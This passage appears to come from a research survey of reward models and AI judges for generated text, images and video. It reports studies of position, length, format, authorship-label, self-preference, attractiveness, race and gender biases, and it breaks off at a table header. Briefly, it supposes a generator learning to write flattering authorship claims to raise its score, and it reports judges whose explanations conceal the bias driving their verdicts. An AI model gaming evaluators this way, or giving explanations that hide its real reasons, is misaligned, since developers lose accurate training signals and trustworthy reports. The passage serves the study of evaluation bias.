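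VideoGen-RewardBench, introduced in the same paper as VideoReward, contains more than 26,500 video pairs with human preferences. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) used two parts of it to test a reward model they had trained on a different dataset, EvalVerse. They count visual quality as a familiar dimension for their model and how well the video matches the prompt as an unfamiliar one.

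Their model first writes a rubric of weighted themes based on the prompt and the quality to be judged, without seeing the video. It then watches the video and scores each theme from 1 to 5. The researchers average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of using the single number it writes. If it assigns 20% to a 3, 50% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, the theme scores 4.1.

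Reading a score from a model's probabilities avoids many of the ties that occur when the model writes its score. Before any training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 240 videos an average written score of 4.75 out of 5, while people gave them an average of 3.65. It gave both videos the same written score in 182 of 240 pairs. Using the probabilities instead left only one tie, and the model ordered 79.5% of the remaining pairs correctly. Adding a rubric spread the scores further but lowered accuracy to 75.4%. The difference is only about nine pairs, but it means a wider spread of scores doesn't by itself indicate better judgement.

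Tang and colleagues then trained the model on 30 preference pairs for each of 16 qualities, or 480 in all. The table gives agreement on VideoGen-RewardBench, leaving out ties.

| Reward model | Visual quality | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| VideoReward (home ground) | 75.6% | 72.2% |
| RewardVerse | 66.0% | 62.3% |
| VisionReward | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| VideoScore2 | 63.0% | 49.7% |
| UnifiedReward | 39.4% | 56.4% |
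| UnifiedReward-Thinking | – | 58.2% |
| VideoScore, version 1.1 | 47.7% | 50.3% |

RewardVerse beat the checklist model, VisionReward, by 7 points on the familiar quality but by only 1.2 on the unfamiliar one, so most of its advantage didn't carry over. It also trailed VideoReward by about 10 points on both. UnifiedReward's 39.4% is too far below 50% to be chance on a benchmark of this size. Either its scores for visual quality conflict with these raters' judgments, or the scores were read incorrectly in the test.

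On EvalVerse the order reverses, so each of the two models does better on its own benchmark. RewardVerse's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with human ratings over ten qualities, while VideoReward's was 0.38, fifth among the seven models. Q-Scorer, which rates picture quality, came second with 0.47 and reached 0.59 on the logic of a video's events. Tang and colleagues suggest that human ratings of such qualities partly depend on how good the picture looks. A reward model could then appear to measure a video's logic when it mainly measures sharpness.

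RewardVerse's lead also depends on the measure. Ordinary correlation takes account of the distances between scores, but by rank correlation, which uses only their order, RewardVerse and VideoScore2 nearly tie, averaging 0.45 and 0.43. Best-of-n selection also uses only the order, so RewardVerse's better spacing would help little there.

### Checking a video before scoring it

In *FIRM-Video*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose that an evaluator should answer specific questions about a video before scoring it. They use a different procedure for each of three qualities.

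To score instruction following, a language model splits the prompt into yes/no questions and rates the importance of each from 1 to 5. A second model answers them from the video's frames, and anything it can't confirm counts as missing. If a prompt asks for a dog (importance 5) running (3) through snow (2) and the snow is missing, the video scores 8 out of 10.

World coherence covers physical plausibility and consistency over time. One model lists the objects and actions in the video without seeing the prompt, so that the list isn't limited to what the user asked for. Another model writes questions about each item, such as whether the dog keeps its shape. This model does see the prompt, so that deliberate fantasy isn't marked down. The system calculates the share of questions each item passes and averages those shares, so that a crowded scene doesn't lose points just because it has more questions.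 For perceptual quality, the evaluator uses a fixed list of defects such as blur and flicker.

Running several large models on every video takes a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model on 88,044 examples that the procedure produced from 29,348 videos. The model writes an analysis and a score in one pass, from eight frames. Its training scores came from AI models, not people, so it can inherit any bias those models share.

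The test set has 250 other videos, which experts scored from 1 to 5 under the same definitions. Each cell below gives the average error in points, then the rank correlation with the experts' scores.

| Evaluator | Instruction following | World coherence | Perceptual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRM-Video-8B | 0.65; 0.69 | 0.86; 0.53 | 0.82; 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before this training | 0.93; 0.60 | 1.79; 0.29 | 1.28; 0.34 |
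| GPT-5 | 0.62; 0.74 | 1.66; 0.49 | 0.95; 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77; 0.71 | 1.27; 0.54 | 1.44; 0.41 |

On world coherence, the small model makes much smaller errors than GPT-5 and Gemini, but all three rank the videos about equally well. Much of what the small model learned was evidently how strictly to apply the scale. Its ranking also improved with training, from a rank correlation of 0.29 to 0.53 on world coherence.

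Some of that improvement carried over to MJ-Bench-Video, a preference benchmark from another team. FIRM-Video training raised the overall score of Qwen3-VL-8B from 21.2% to 27.8% and that of InternVL3-8B from 27.2% to 31.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large judge without this training, scored higher than both at 33.1%. The benchmark gives one point for a correct choice and half a point for a correctly identified tie, so even a perfect evaluator would score below 100% if the set contains ties. The percentages therefore can't be compared directly with the accuracy expected from guessing, and the ranking of the models is more informative.

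### Reward models tied to one generator

Two studies from 2026 take another approach, which is to fit the reward model to the generator it will train. In *GenRM-Flow*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) use the generator itself as the reward model. They first train a copy of it on preference pairs, using DPO or a similar method. To score a video, they add noise to it, then have both the trained copy and the original predict how to remove the noise. The score is

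r = β × average of (error of the original − error of the trained copy)

where β is a constant. Preference training makes the copy better at reconstructing the kind of video people liked, so a video that the copy reconstructs better than the original does gets a high score. The method also works on noisy, half-finished videos, which an ordinary reward model can't assess well.

Fu and colleagues collected 48,757 videos from ten generators and had 40 trained annotators compare them for motion quality. After they removed ties and comparisons with low agreement, 84,597 pairs remained. On 4,800 held-out pairs, a 14-billion-parameter version of their reward model agreed with the annotators 89.0% of the time. VideoReward's method, trained on the same data with a newer vision-language model, reached 78.3%. A method that adds a separate scoring network to a video generator's internal features reached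 82.6%.

These figures come from test data that is unusually close to the training data. The researchers held out pairs at random, and each video appears in about three and a half pairs on average, so most test pairs probably include a video that was also in the training data. A model could do well partly by memorizing which videos usually win. The comparison between methods is still informative because they all had this advantage, but 89% is a poor guide to accuracy on new prompts or videos from a new generator.

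Weng and colleagues keep a separate reward model but change which real images it learns from. To teach it an attribute such as an oil-painting look, they have the generator draw each prompt twice from the same random starting point, once with the attribute and once without. They sort real training images by how close they are to these two sets of generated images, and control how often each group of real images appears in training. They also add real images with similar content but without the attribute, so that the reward model can't rely on the subject or setting.

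The team tested the method by using each reward model to train a generator and measuring how strongly the attribute then appeared, on a percentile scale. The new method raised the score from 57.3 to 62.9 for muscular figures, from 74.5 to 76.1 for oil painting and from 72.9 to 74.4 for faded vintage photographs, compared with a reward model trained on the unsorted real images. For anime video it made almost no difference (68.6 and 68.7). The team measured the attributes with classifiers it had trained itself, so the gains may not match what people would see.

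In these experiments, training the reward model only on the generator's own pictures did worse than training it on unsorted real images for all four attributes, even though this simpler approach removes the mismatch altogether. When the generator draws an attribute weakly or wrongly, its pictures are poor training examples of that attribute.

### Have large vision-language models solved the problem?

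*Auto-Rubric as Reward* argues that large vision-language models already encode what people prefer and lack only a stable way to apply it. The image results support this view. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within 0.3 points of HPSv3 on HPSv3's own benchmark and beat it by 15 points on Multimodal RewardBench 2. Gemini's scores were high as well as steady, which matters because steadiness alone would be weak evidence. A general-purpose judge isn't tuned to one benchmark's data, so it has no such advantage to lose on another.

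But the near-perfect results are on spatial relations, where a picture can be right or wrong. Gemini agreed with people about 75% of the time on general preferences and 61% of the time on EditReward-Bench. We can't say how much of the remaining disagreement is error without knowing how often two people agree on the same pairs. The large judges also vary more on video. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the four evaluators on instruction following in the FIRM-Video test, but its scores for world coherence were off by an average of 1.66 points on a five-point scale.

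Display order also affects agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 91.7% of the time when HPDv3's pairs were in their original order, but 61.5% of the time when the two images were swapped. The table gives the average, 76.6%. This gap can arise only if the original order usually puts the preferred image in the same position, so testing in that order alone would have greatly overstated the judge's agreement with people.

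The two figures also imply that reversing the order changed Gemini's choice in somewhere between 30% and 47% of pairs. Where its choice stayed the same, it matched people's at least 88% of the time. A developer could therefore get much more reliable labels by showing each pair in both orders and discarding those where the choice changed. This would remove at least 30% of the pairs, probably including many of the closest ones, which matter most for improving a good generator.

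Cost also limits the use of large judges in training. Reinforcement learning requires judging every batch of new images, and Tang and colleagues consider the leading commercial models too expensive for that. Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since these tests, and prices may fall, but for now many developers train against smaller evaluators. Qwen3-VL-8B is small enough for this purpose, but its score fell by nearly 10 points between the two image benchmarks, so a vision-language model is not necessarily a reliable evaluator of unfamiliar images.

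## Controlled edits to text: length, format, order and authorship

Held-out agreement shows how often an evaluator and people choose differently, but not why. To find the cause, researchers keep the content of a text fixed, change one feature and count how often the verdict changes. If a judge prefers answer A to answer B, but switches to B when B is reformatted as a list, the list format is the likely reason.

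How much a controlled edit proves about evaluator bias depends on what it changes. Swapping the display order or the author's name doesn't change the text, so a different verdict can't reflect a change in quality. Lengthening a story or altering its tone does change the text, so researchers have to show that its quality stayed the same.

### Swapping the order

Suppose a judge compares a story about a lighthouse with one about a night bus. It gives the lighthouse story a 70% chance of being better when that story comes first, and 40% when it comes second. The average, 55%, estimates the judge's preference without the effect of position, which shifts the result by 15 points in either direction. If the judge reports only a winner, it picks whichever story comes first. Averaging the two verdicts then gives a tie, which removes the bias but also loses the judge's slight preference for the lighthouse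 story.

An early study of general chat answers, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), found that most judges favoured the first position. More recently, Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five judges on general tasks and found position effects of at most 0.04. Chen and colleagues found that reversing the order changed GPT-5.2's choice in 46% of writing pairs. The last two results can both hold, because a judge can change its choice often without favouring either position overall. If it picks the text shown first in both orders for 23 of 100 pairs, and the text shown second in both orders for another 23, its choice changes in 46 pairs but the two effects cancel out. Choices also change more often when the texts are closely matched, because a small influence is enough to reverse the verdict.

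### Changing only the label

Several experiments labelled texts with false information about their origin. *The Silent Judge* (2025) used 100 pairs of LitBench stories and 100 pairs of long answers to factual questions. It labelled one text in each pair as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapped the labels. On the stories, the swap shifted GPT-4o's verdicts towards the "new" text by 16% and Gemini's by 4%. Labelling one text's author as human and the other's as unknown shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 14% on stories and 7% on factual answers. The paper concludes that source labels matter more in creative writing, but the difference between 14% and 7% is only seven pairs, which could be chance.

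Some judges are much more sensitive. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), date labels shifted Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on LitBench stories by 71%, and source labels shifted them by 25%. Across the tests, judges ranked expert sources highest, followed by human, language model and unknown sources. Their written explanations almost never mentioned the label, so a developer who checked for this bias by reading them would miss nearly all of it.

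Authorship labels affect people too. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style*, which retells one trivial incident in 99 styles, and found that both human and AI evaluators favoured texts labelled as human-written. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) put the labels in the filenames of 90 academic texts, essays and reports. The general preference for human authors was small, but effects specific to the context were often larger, so a small average can hide large changes to individual scores. Texts without an informative label often did worse than those labelled as AI.

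A judge can therefore favour AI prose and human names at the same time, as the readers in *Bot or not* did. Developers can prevent the bias towards human names more easily than most other biases, by removing names, dates and filenames before scoring. A generator could still learn to write a flattering claim about its author into the story itself, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Length, lists and tone

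*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested whether judges prefer answers padded with repetition. It took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and inserted the reworded list before the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. GPT-4 failed much less often than the other judges, although all of them correctly declared a tie between two identical answers. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) later found that some judges favoured answers lengthened by padding, while others marked them down.

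These studies started from biases that the researchers already suspected. *Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint, starts from human choices instead. It first collects cases where people and a model judge disagree and searches them for features that explain the disagreement. A feature that raises a text's appeal to people and its rating by the judge equally would not stand out in this search. The method then takes cases where people and the judge agree, edits one feature at a time, and counts how often the judge's choice reverses.

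The search drew on 1,830 cases of unanimous mismatch between people and models in five public preference datasets, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). Recasting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed the verdict 28.6% of the time on average across judges. The figures for the other four features were:

| Feature | Mean reversal rate |
|---|---|
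| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

EconoTimes also gives 28.6% as the mean for all five features, but the five figures average 16%. GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its verdicts after list rewrites and, in a separate test, 36.6% after changes in length.

The smaller rates are hard to interpret without a baseline, because a judge may reverse some close verdicts after any rewording, even a neutral one. If neutral rewording reversed 5% of verdicts, narrative structure would account for only about three points of its 7.9%, while the effect of lists would remain large. The features also describe ways of presenting an answer, so we can't infer from these rates how a judge would react to, for example, a story with more dialogue.

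*Auditing the Judge* corrects a judge without retraining it, by using regression to estimate how strongly each feature affects the verdict and then removing that effect. Suppose a judge favours answer A by 0.5 Bradley-Terry points, but A's list format adds 0.8 to its score. The corrected score favours B by 0.3. EconoTimes reports that the correction reversed about 31.8% of the shifts caused by bias in the preprint's tests.

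### When length or structure is part of quality

A judge that rewards longer answers or lists isn't necessarily biased, because a longer answer may explain more and a list may be easier to use. People also share some of these preferences, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found with lists.

Soumik tested this objection with two kinds of edit. The first made answers longer. Llama and two Gemini models preferred the longer version, with effects of 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12) and GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04). The second cut one response short, leaving it incomplete. All five judges chose the complete response 88% to 100% of the time. Claude's preferences, for example, can't come from length alone, because it chose complete responses over truncated ones but did not favour longer answers in general. GPT-4o's near-neutral result is also compatible with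 its 36.6% reversal rate in *Auditing the Judge*, since reversals towards longer and shorter answers can cancel out.

Format had the largest effect in Soumik's tests, between 0.10 and 0.76 depending on the judge, mostly in favour of text with headings, bold type and bullets over plain prose. If the formatted answer is also longer, this measurement may partly reflect length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) limits this problem in a benchmark built from general instructions by excluding, for every bias except length, pairs in which the rejected answer is more than twice as long as the chosen one. Length can still affect the results within that limit, and LitBench balances length more strictly.

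The most direct control is to show the edited pairs to human raters as well. If an added list changes the judge's preference but not the raters', the judge overvalues lists relative to those raters. If both preferences change, the edit may have improved the answer, or the judge and the raters may share a bias. This control is especially important for fiction, where few edits are neutral. A paragraph of description that adds no plot can still weaken a chase scene by slowing it down, or improve a death scene by adding a pause.

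Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested judges on existing pairs instead of editing texts. They labelled 150 samples from RubricBench, a benchmark for rubric-based evaluation, as cases of length, formatting or tone bias (50 each). Nine judges and generative reward models evaluated the samples with and without a rubric. The table gives the average result for all nine and individual results for two of the judges.

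| | Length, without → with rubric | Formatting, without → with rubric | Tone, without → with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine | 48% → 75% | 42% → 70% | 51% → 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 62% → 78% | 50% → 76% | 50% → 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% → 68% | 28% → 74% | 50% → 82% |

DeepSeek's 28% and 30% are too low to be the result of guessing, so length and format biased it towards the wrong answer. Fifty pairs are too few for most other comparisons, because the sampling error is about 14 points. Without a rubric, the average on tone was no better than chance, although Yu and colleagues consider tone the easiest of the three for models to handle.

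Every model did better with a rubric. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, which helps a judge recognise one, so the improvement doesn't show that the models became less sensitive to length or format. Repeating an edit that changes only the length, with and without the rubric, would show whether the rubric reduced their sensitivity to length.

### Do judges prefer their own writing?

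A model may pick its own answer because it is biased or because that answer is better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two across 20 models by comparing only answers of about equal quality. Each model answered 100 prompts from AlpacaEval, a general collection that includes some writing tasks. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Three experts also grouped 1,000 answers by quality. Their groupings matched the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, most of which had been chosen to be close in quality.

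Each of the 20 models then judged its own answer against equally good ones from other models, in both orders. Self-preference is

β = ρ_own − ρ_other

where ρ_own is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times. For ρ_other, the researchers take pairs written entirely by other models, designate one answer as the target, and count how often the judge picks the target both times. They also gave each judge 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better.

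| Judge | ρ_own | ρ_other | Self-preference | Correct on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points | 87% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 0 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points | 84% |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no reliable preference. A judge could be good at recognising the better answer and still be biased, as LongCat was. Llama-3.2-3B looks impartial only because it almost never made the same choice when the order of the answers changed.

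Subtracting ρ_other doesn't remove general tastes for length or style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. The formula counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target, so ρ_other is half the share of pairs in which the judge makes the same choice after the two answers swap positions. Subtracting it corrects for judges that follow the display order, but a judge that likes long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. Having other judges compare the same pairs would help separate the two explanations. If they also preferred LongCat's answers, the cause would be something in the text, whereas self-preference would be the better explanation if only LongCat preferred them.

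Judges' measured bias toward their own answers fell when they had to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of those choices decided the verdict. Across four models that strongly favoured their own answers, the bias fell by 31.5% on average, and LongCat's fell by 69.9%. Asking judges to reason before giving an overall verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

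For stories, the best evidence comes from a small experiment in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026). Language models trained to have different characters gave different scores to identical stories. They favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly, and belonging to the same family didn't help a judge to recognise the author's character. A developer who gives a model a new character may therefore change its scores as a judge, even if its preference for its own writing stays small. For example, if the model gives higher scores to stories with gentle endings than it did before, training on those scores will produce more gentle endings.

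### Leniency

Some judges give nearly everything a high score. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' originality scores with those of human raters on 200 responses to a creative problem-solving test, in which each response works through six steps from identifying a problem to planning a solution. Every ordinary way of prompting the models produced scores bunched near the top of the scale. In training, bunching does more harm than a bonus added to every score, because it hides the differences that the generator should learn from.

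Wang and colleagues reduced the bunching by having one model extract evidence about each response and other models score that evidence without seeing the original text. Agreement with people, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.24 to 0.64 on the problem-solving test and from 0.36 to 0.71 on a story-writing test. The drawback for fiction is that a judge given only notes about a story can't evaluate its sentences.

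The team also reports less bias towards length, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between the length of the final plan and its development score was only 5.81% lower than with direct scoring, so a correlation of 0.50 would have become 0.47. No one edited the plans to test whether length caused the higher scores. The development score also measures how detailed a plan is, and a detailed plan usually needs more words. The correlation between length and the human raters' scores would show how much correlation to expect from an unbiased judge.

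## Controlled edits to images and video: beauty, race, gender and motion

A researcher can swap the author's name on a story without changing the text, but few image edits change only the intended attribute. Software that makes a face look older may also change the lighting, and a generator asked to redraw a doctor as a woman may add earrings. Studies of visual reward models therefore supplement their edits with other evidence, such as ratings of real photographs or images generated under a reward model's guidance.

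### Attractive faces, from raters to leaderboards

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced an attractiveness bias from raters to reward models to generated faces. They first had 47 raters each rank 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described every face as AI-generated, but half were photographs of real people. Some raters ranked by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". The raters then scored each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

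The photographs provide the cleanest comparison because none contains a generator's mistakes. When raters ranked two photographs in the same set, they tended to put the face they found more attractive higher, both when the instruction asked only about fidelity (p = 0.0018) and when it used the aesthetic wording (p = 0.0006). The link was stronger under the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028), so a narrower question seems to reduce the bias without removing it. However, raters judged attractiveness after ranking the photographs, so some may have called a face attractive because they had just ranked it first. Attractiveness ratings from a separate group would rule this out.

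The researchers then used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard with two imaginary generators. One was credited with the less attractive real photographs and the other with the more attractive AI faces, and the raters' actual preferences decided each match. Over 10,000 simulations, the AI faces finished an average of 124 Elo points ahead. In Elo, a rating system from chess, that lead means winning about 67% of matches. When the photographs were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, which means winning about 52%.

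The second lead is smaller partly because the gap in attractiveness was smaller, at 10 points on a 100-point scale compared with 34 in the first simulation. A straight line through the two results would put the AI faces at most about 19 Elo points ahead of equally attractive photographs, so the raters apparently didn't see the photographs as much better. The simulation therefore shows that attractiveness can determine which image raters prefer when fidelity is similar, but it is weak evidence that attractiveness outweighs visible flaws. Mannering and colleagues describe it as a constructed scenario, not a measurement of any existing leaderboard.

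One example comes closer to showing that attractiveness can outweigh visible flaws. Four reward models scored an attractive face by Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator from 2022, above an unattractive one by GPT-Image-2, from 2026. The Stable Diffusion face has misshapen irises and unnatural teeth. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it shows only that such a result is possible.

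### Editing forty features of a face

To test reward models directly, the team took 100 portraits from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. They edited the portraits with a diffusion autoencoder, a network that can strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time. They edited each attribute in each portrait at four random strengths, which produced 16,000 images. Each reward model scored the images with the caption "a photo of a face", and the team calculated how closely the scores followed the strength of each edit.

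The correlation with attractiveness was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS, another model trained on human choices. No other attribute correlated more strongly for any of the four. ImageReward had a weaker correlation with attractiveness, at 0.30, and its strongest correlation was with narrow eyes (−0.39). PickScore and HPSv2.1 were trained starting from CLIP. Attractiveness was not among CLIP's five strongest correlations, which suggests that the two models learned the preference from human choices.

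ImageReward's raters scored fidelity and the match with the prompt before ranking the images, which may have kept their attention on quality. This explanation fits the result of the rater study, but ImageReward also differs from the other models in its underlying network and training images, so its lower bias isn't enough to show that the instructions made the difference. When a language model wrote a specific caption for each face, ImageReward's correlation disappeared, while the other models' correlations remained but were mostly weaker.

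An edit labelled "attractive" can change several things at once. PickScore also rose with "young" (0.56) and "oval face" (0.55), and HPSv2.1 fell with "chubby" (−0.58). The editing software might also produce cleaner images when it moves a face towards looks common in its training data. The researchers therefore checked unedited photographs, using HPSv3 because its training data included real images. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two collections. Editing faults therefore can't be the whole explanation, but attractiveness accounts for only about 12% of the variation in HPSv3's scores on real faces.

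### Asking for an unattractive face

A modest correlation can have a large effect when a system searches for the highest score. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO, which repeatedly adjusts the random noise an image generator starts from to raise the reward, without changing the generator's weights. They used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and the reward model HPSv2.1.

Before guidance, the generator PixArt-α followed the prompt well, and its faces had an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 rounds of guidance, the average was 0.87, and the HPSv2.1 score had risen from 0.284 to 0.348. For SDXL-Turbo, another generator, attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69. The HPSv2.1 score gained more from a more attractive face than it lost from ignoring the prompt, even though HPSv2.1 receives the prompt as well as the picture.

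A smaller test used 100 images for each of three prompts, which asked for an attractive face, an unattractive face or just a face. Guidance made the faces very attractive for all three prompts. According to an automatic classifier, 61 of the 300 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, and nearly all those that changed age became younger.

The attractiveness figures come from a network that was trained on people's ratings of photographs and matched the labels on 81% of held-out CelebA images. The network could be scoring smooth skin or soft lighting as attractiveness. That might account for part of the increase, though the sample pictures in the paper also show the faces becoming conventionally attractive.

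The same network supplies the numbers for a correction. If S is the reward model's score and A the predicted attractiveness of the face, the corrected score is

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

The researchers choose β₀ and β₁ to minimise

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. In the second, I is the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, which is zero when knowing one reveals nothing about the other. λ sets the weight of this second term. If β₀ were −2, a face rated 0.9 would lose 1.8 points and a face rated 0.4 would lose 0.8, reducing the first face's lead by one point.

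They fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each generator and tested it on 9,000 more. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction cut the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four reward models and five generators, no correlation exceeded 0.11 after correction.

These results concern only scores, so they don't show whether a generator guided by the corrected score would still drift towards attractive faces. The same predictor supplies A for both the correction and the test, so the test can't detect any aspect of attractiveness that the predictor misses. The correction suits only prompts that don't mention looks, because if a user asked for an attractive face, it would penalise the pictures that followed the request.

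### Race, gender and sexualised images

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used three collections of matched pictures that differ mainly in the person's perceived race or gender. They paired the pictures with prompts about character, status and occupation, and compared the scores within each matched set.

HPS (the family that includes HPSv2) and ImageReward ranked pictures of white people highest on average and pictures of Asian people lowest. The order stayed the same for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest", so the models seem to give pictures of white people a general bonus rather than associate white people with praise. VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether a picture shows what the text describes. It ranked white people highest for positive descriptions and significantly lower for negative ones,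 which suggests that it does associate them with praise.

The models tended to score men's faces higher for jobs that mostly men hold in the United States and women's faces higher for jobs that mostly women hold. The effect was weaker for pictures that also showed uniforms or workplaces. This may be because a reward model uses gender as a clue when nothing else in the picture indicates the job. That can't be the full explanation, because men's faces also scored higher for many jobs held mostly by women, while the reverse did not occur for jobs held mostly by men.

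The matched pictures sometimes also differ in earrings, facial hair or background. The average ranks show the order of the groups but not how far apart their scores are. Human raters didn't compare the same pictures, so the experiment can't show whether the reward models exaggerate people's preferences or merely reproduce them.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also used ReNO to test how these scores affect new images. They prompted three generators for full-body photographs of people in ordinary situations, such as eating pizza or riding a bike. When they optimised the images for PickScore, the share that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The researchers acknowledge that such classifiers may flag some bodies more readily than others, but the share of exposed skin, which doesn't depend on that judgement, rose 2.3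 times as much for women as for men.

Changes of race were harder to test because the generators rarely draw a Black or Asian doctor when the prompt says only "doctor". The team searched for starting noise that would produce such an image, first with a prompt that named the gender and then with the neutral prompt. They then optimised that noise for each reward model and classified the person's race before and after by comparing the images with photographs of people who had reported their own race.

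After optimisation for HPS, the classifier labelled the person as white in 89.2% of pictures that had started with someone who was not white. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Pictures that started with a white person almost always still showed a white person afterwards.

This could happen even with a neutral reward. If a generator draws white doctors by default and draws others only from carefully chosen noise, almost any change to the noise might bring the default back. To check this, the researchers reversed the objective so that the adjustments lowered the score. People of other races then mostly kept their appearance, so the direction of the reward must matter, not just the change to the noise.

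The effect on gender depended on the reward model and the prompt. In these occupational scenes, optimising for ImageReward turned 39% of women into men, and optimising for CLIP turned 26%. In the attractiveness study, optimising for HPSv2.1 had instead shifted faces towards looking female. So a developer can't assume that a bias found with one reward model or kind of prompt will have the same direction with another.

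### From image rewards to biased video

Developers often train video generators with image reward models that score individual frames. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tracked gender and ethnicity through each step of that process, using 42 activities such as baking, reading and fishing.

The evidence is weakest for the first step, the human choices. When HPDv2 raters chose between an image of a man and one of a woman, they favoured men in 18 of the 26 activities that had enough pairs. Pick-a-Pic users favoured women in 11 of 18 activities. If men and women were equally likely to be favoured in each activity, splits at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time for HPDv2 and 48% for Pick-a-Pic. White people accounted for 43% of the ethnicity preferences in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, but that would indicate a bias only if they made up a smaller share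 of the images on offer.

For the second step, the researchers had the image generator FLUX draw men and women doing the same activities, with 100 images per prompt. They scored the images with a prompt that mentioned only a "person", then measured the gap between men's and women's average scores in standard deviations. For the third, they trained a video generator with each reward model and counted the men and women in its videos. They also built two deliberately biased reward models, using 2.94 million pairs in which the man always won or the woman always won. The table converts the paper's gender balance scores into the share of men.

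| Reward model used in training | Men's average score minus women's | Men in the generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

In every case the generator shifted in the direction the scores predicted, but the scores did not predict the size of the shift. HPSv2.1 favoured women only slightly, yet it reduced the share of men by more than the reward model built for that purpose, whose preference was over seven times as strong. A developer can therefore test a reward model on still images to predict which way a generator will shift, but not how far.

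Cai and colleagues chose not to train a neutral reward model. They argue that a neutral reward would leave the generator's bias toward men in place, so the reward has to favor women. This makes the correction specific to one generator. If a generator already drew equal numbers of men and women, the same reward model would probably make it draw more women than men.

The results for ethnicity don't follow the same pattern. When a prompt said only "person", about 89% of the untuned generator's videos showed a white person. Training changed this to about 87% with HPSv2.0, 93% with HPSv2.1 and 88% with PickScore. The paper reports that HPSv2.1 improved the balance for white people, even though their share rose. Its measure subtracts an equal share from each group's actual share, and the published figures add up only if the equal share is calculated without the groups that never appeared. Four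 groups appeared before training, so the equal share was 25%. Only two appeared afterwards, which raised it to 50% and made the white majority look smaller.

HPSv2.0 also scored pictures of white people slightly below average in this study, but Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked them highest. One study used scenes of everyday activities and the other mostly used matched portraits and occupational pictures. The two studies also summarised the scores differently. We can't say that HPS favours white people in general until someone runs both sets of images through the same version of the model.

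In video, training can also change how consistently a person's gender appears from frame to frame. Vision-language models labelled the person's gender in 16 frames of each clip. The label stayed the same throughout 88.5% of the untuned generator's videos and 98.3% of its videos after training with HPSv2.0. The training improved quality by making people look more consistent, but it also increased the proportion of men.

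### Damaging a video on purpose

All these experiments test whether an evaluator responds to something it should ignore. The opposite test is to make a video worse in a known way and check whether the evaluator rates it below the original. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,000 pairs of original and damaged videos, 1,000 for each of eight kinds of damage. The original should always win, so nobody has to label the pairs one by one. People compared 45 pairs of each kind to confirm that the damage was visible.

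The table gives the share of pairs on which nine reward models, and people, preferred the original. Ties count as wrong.

| Second video | Median reward model | Best reward model | People |
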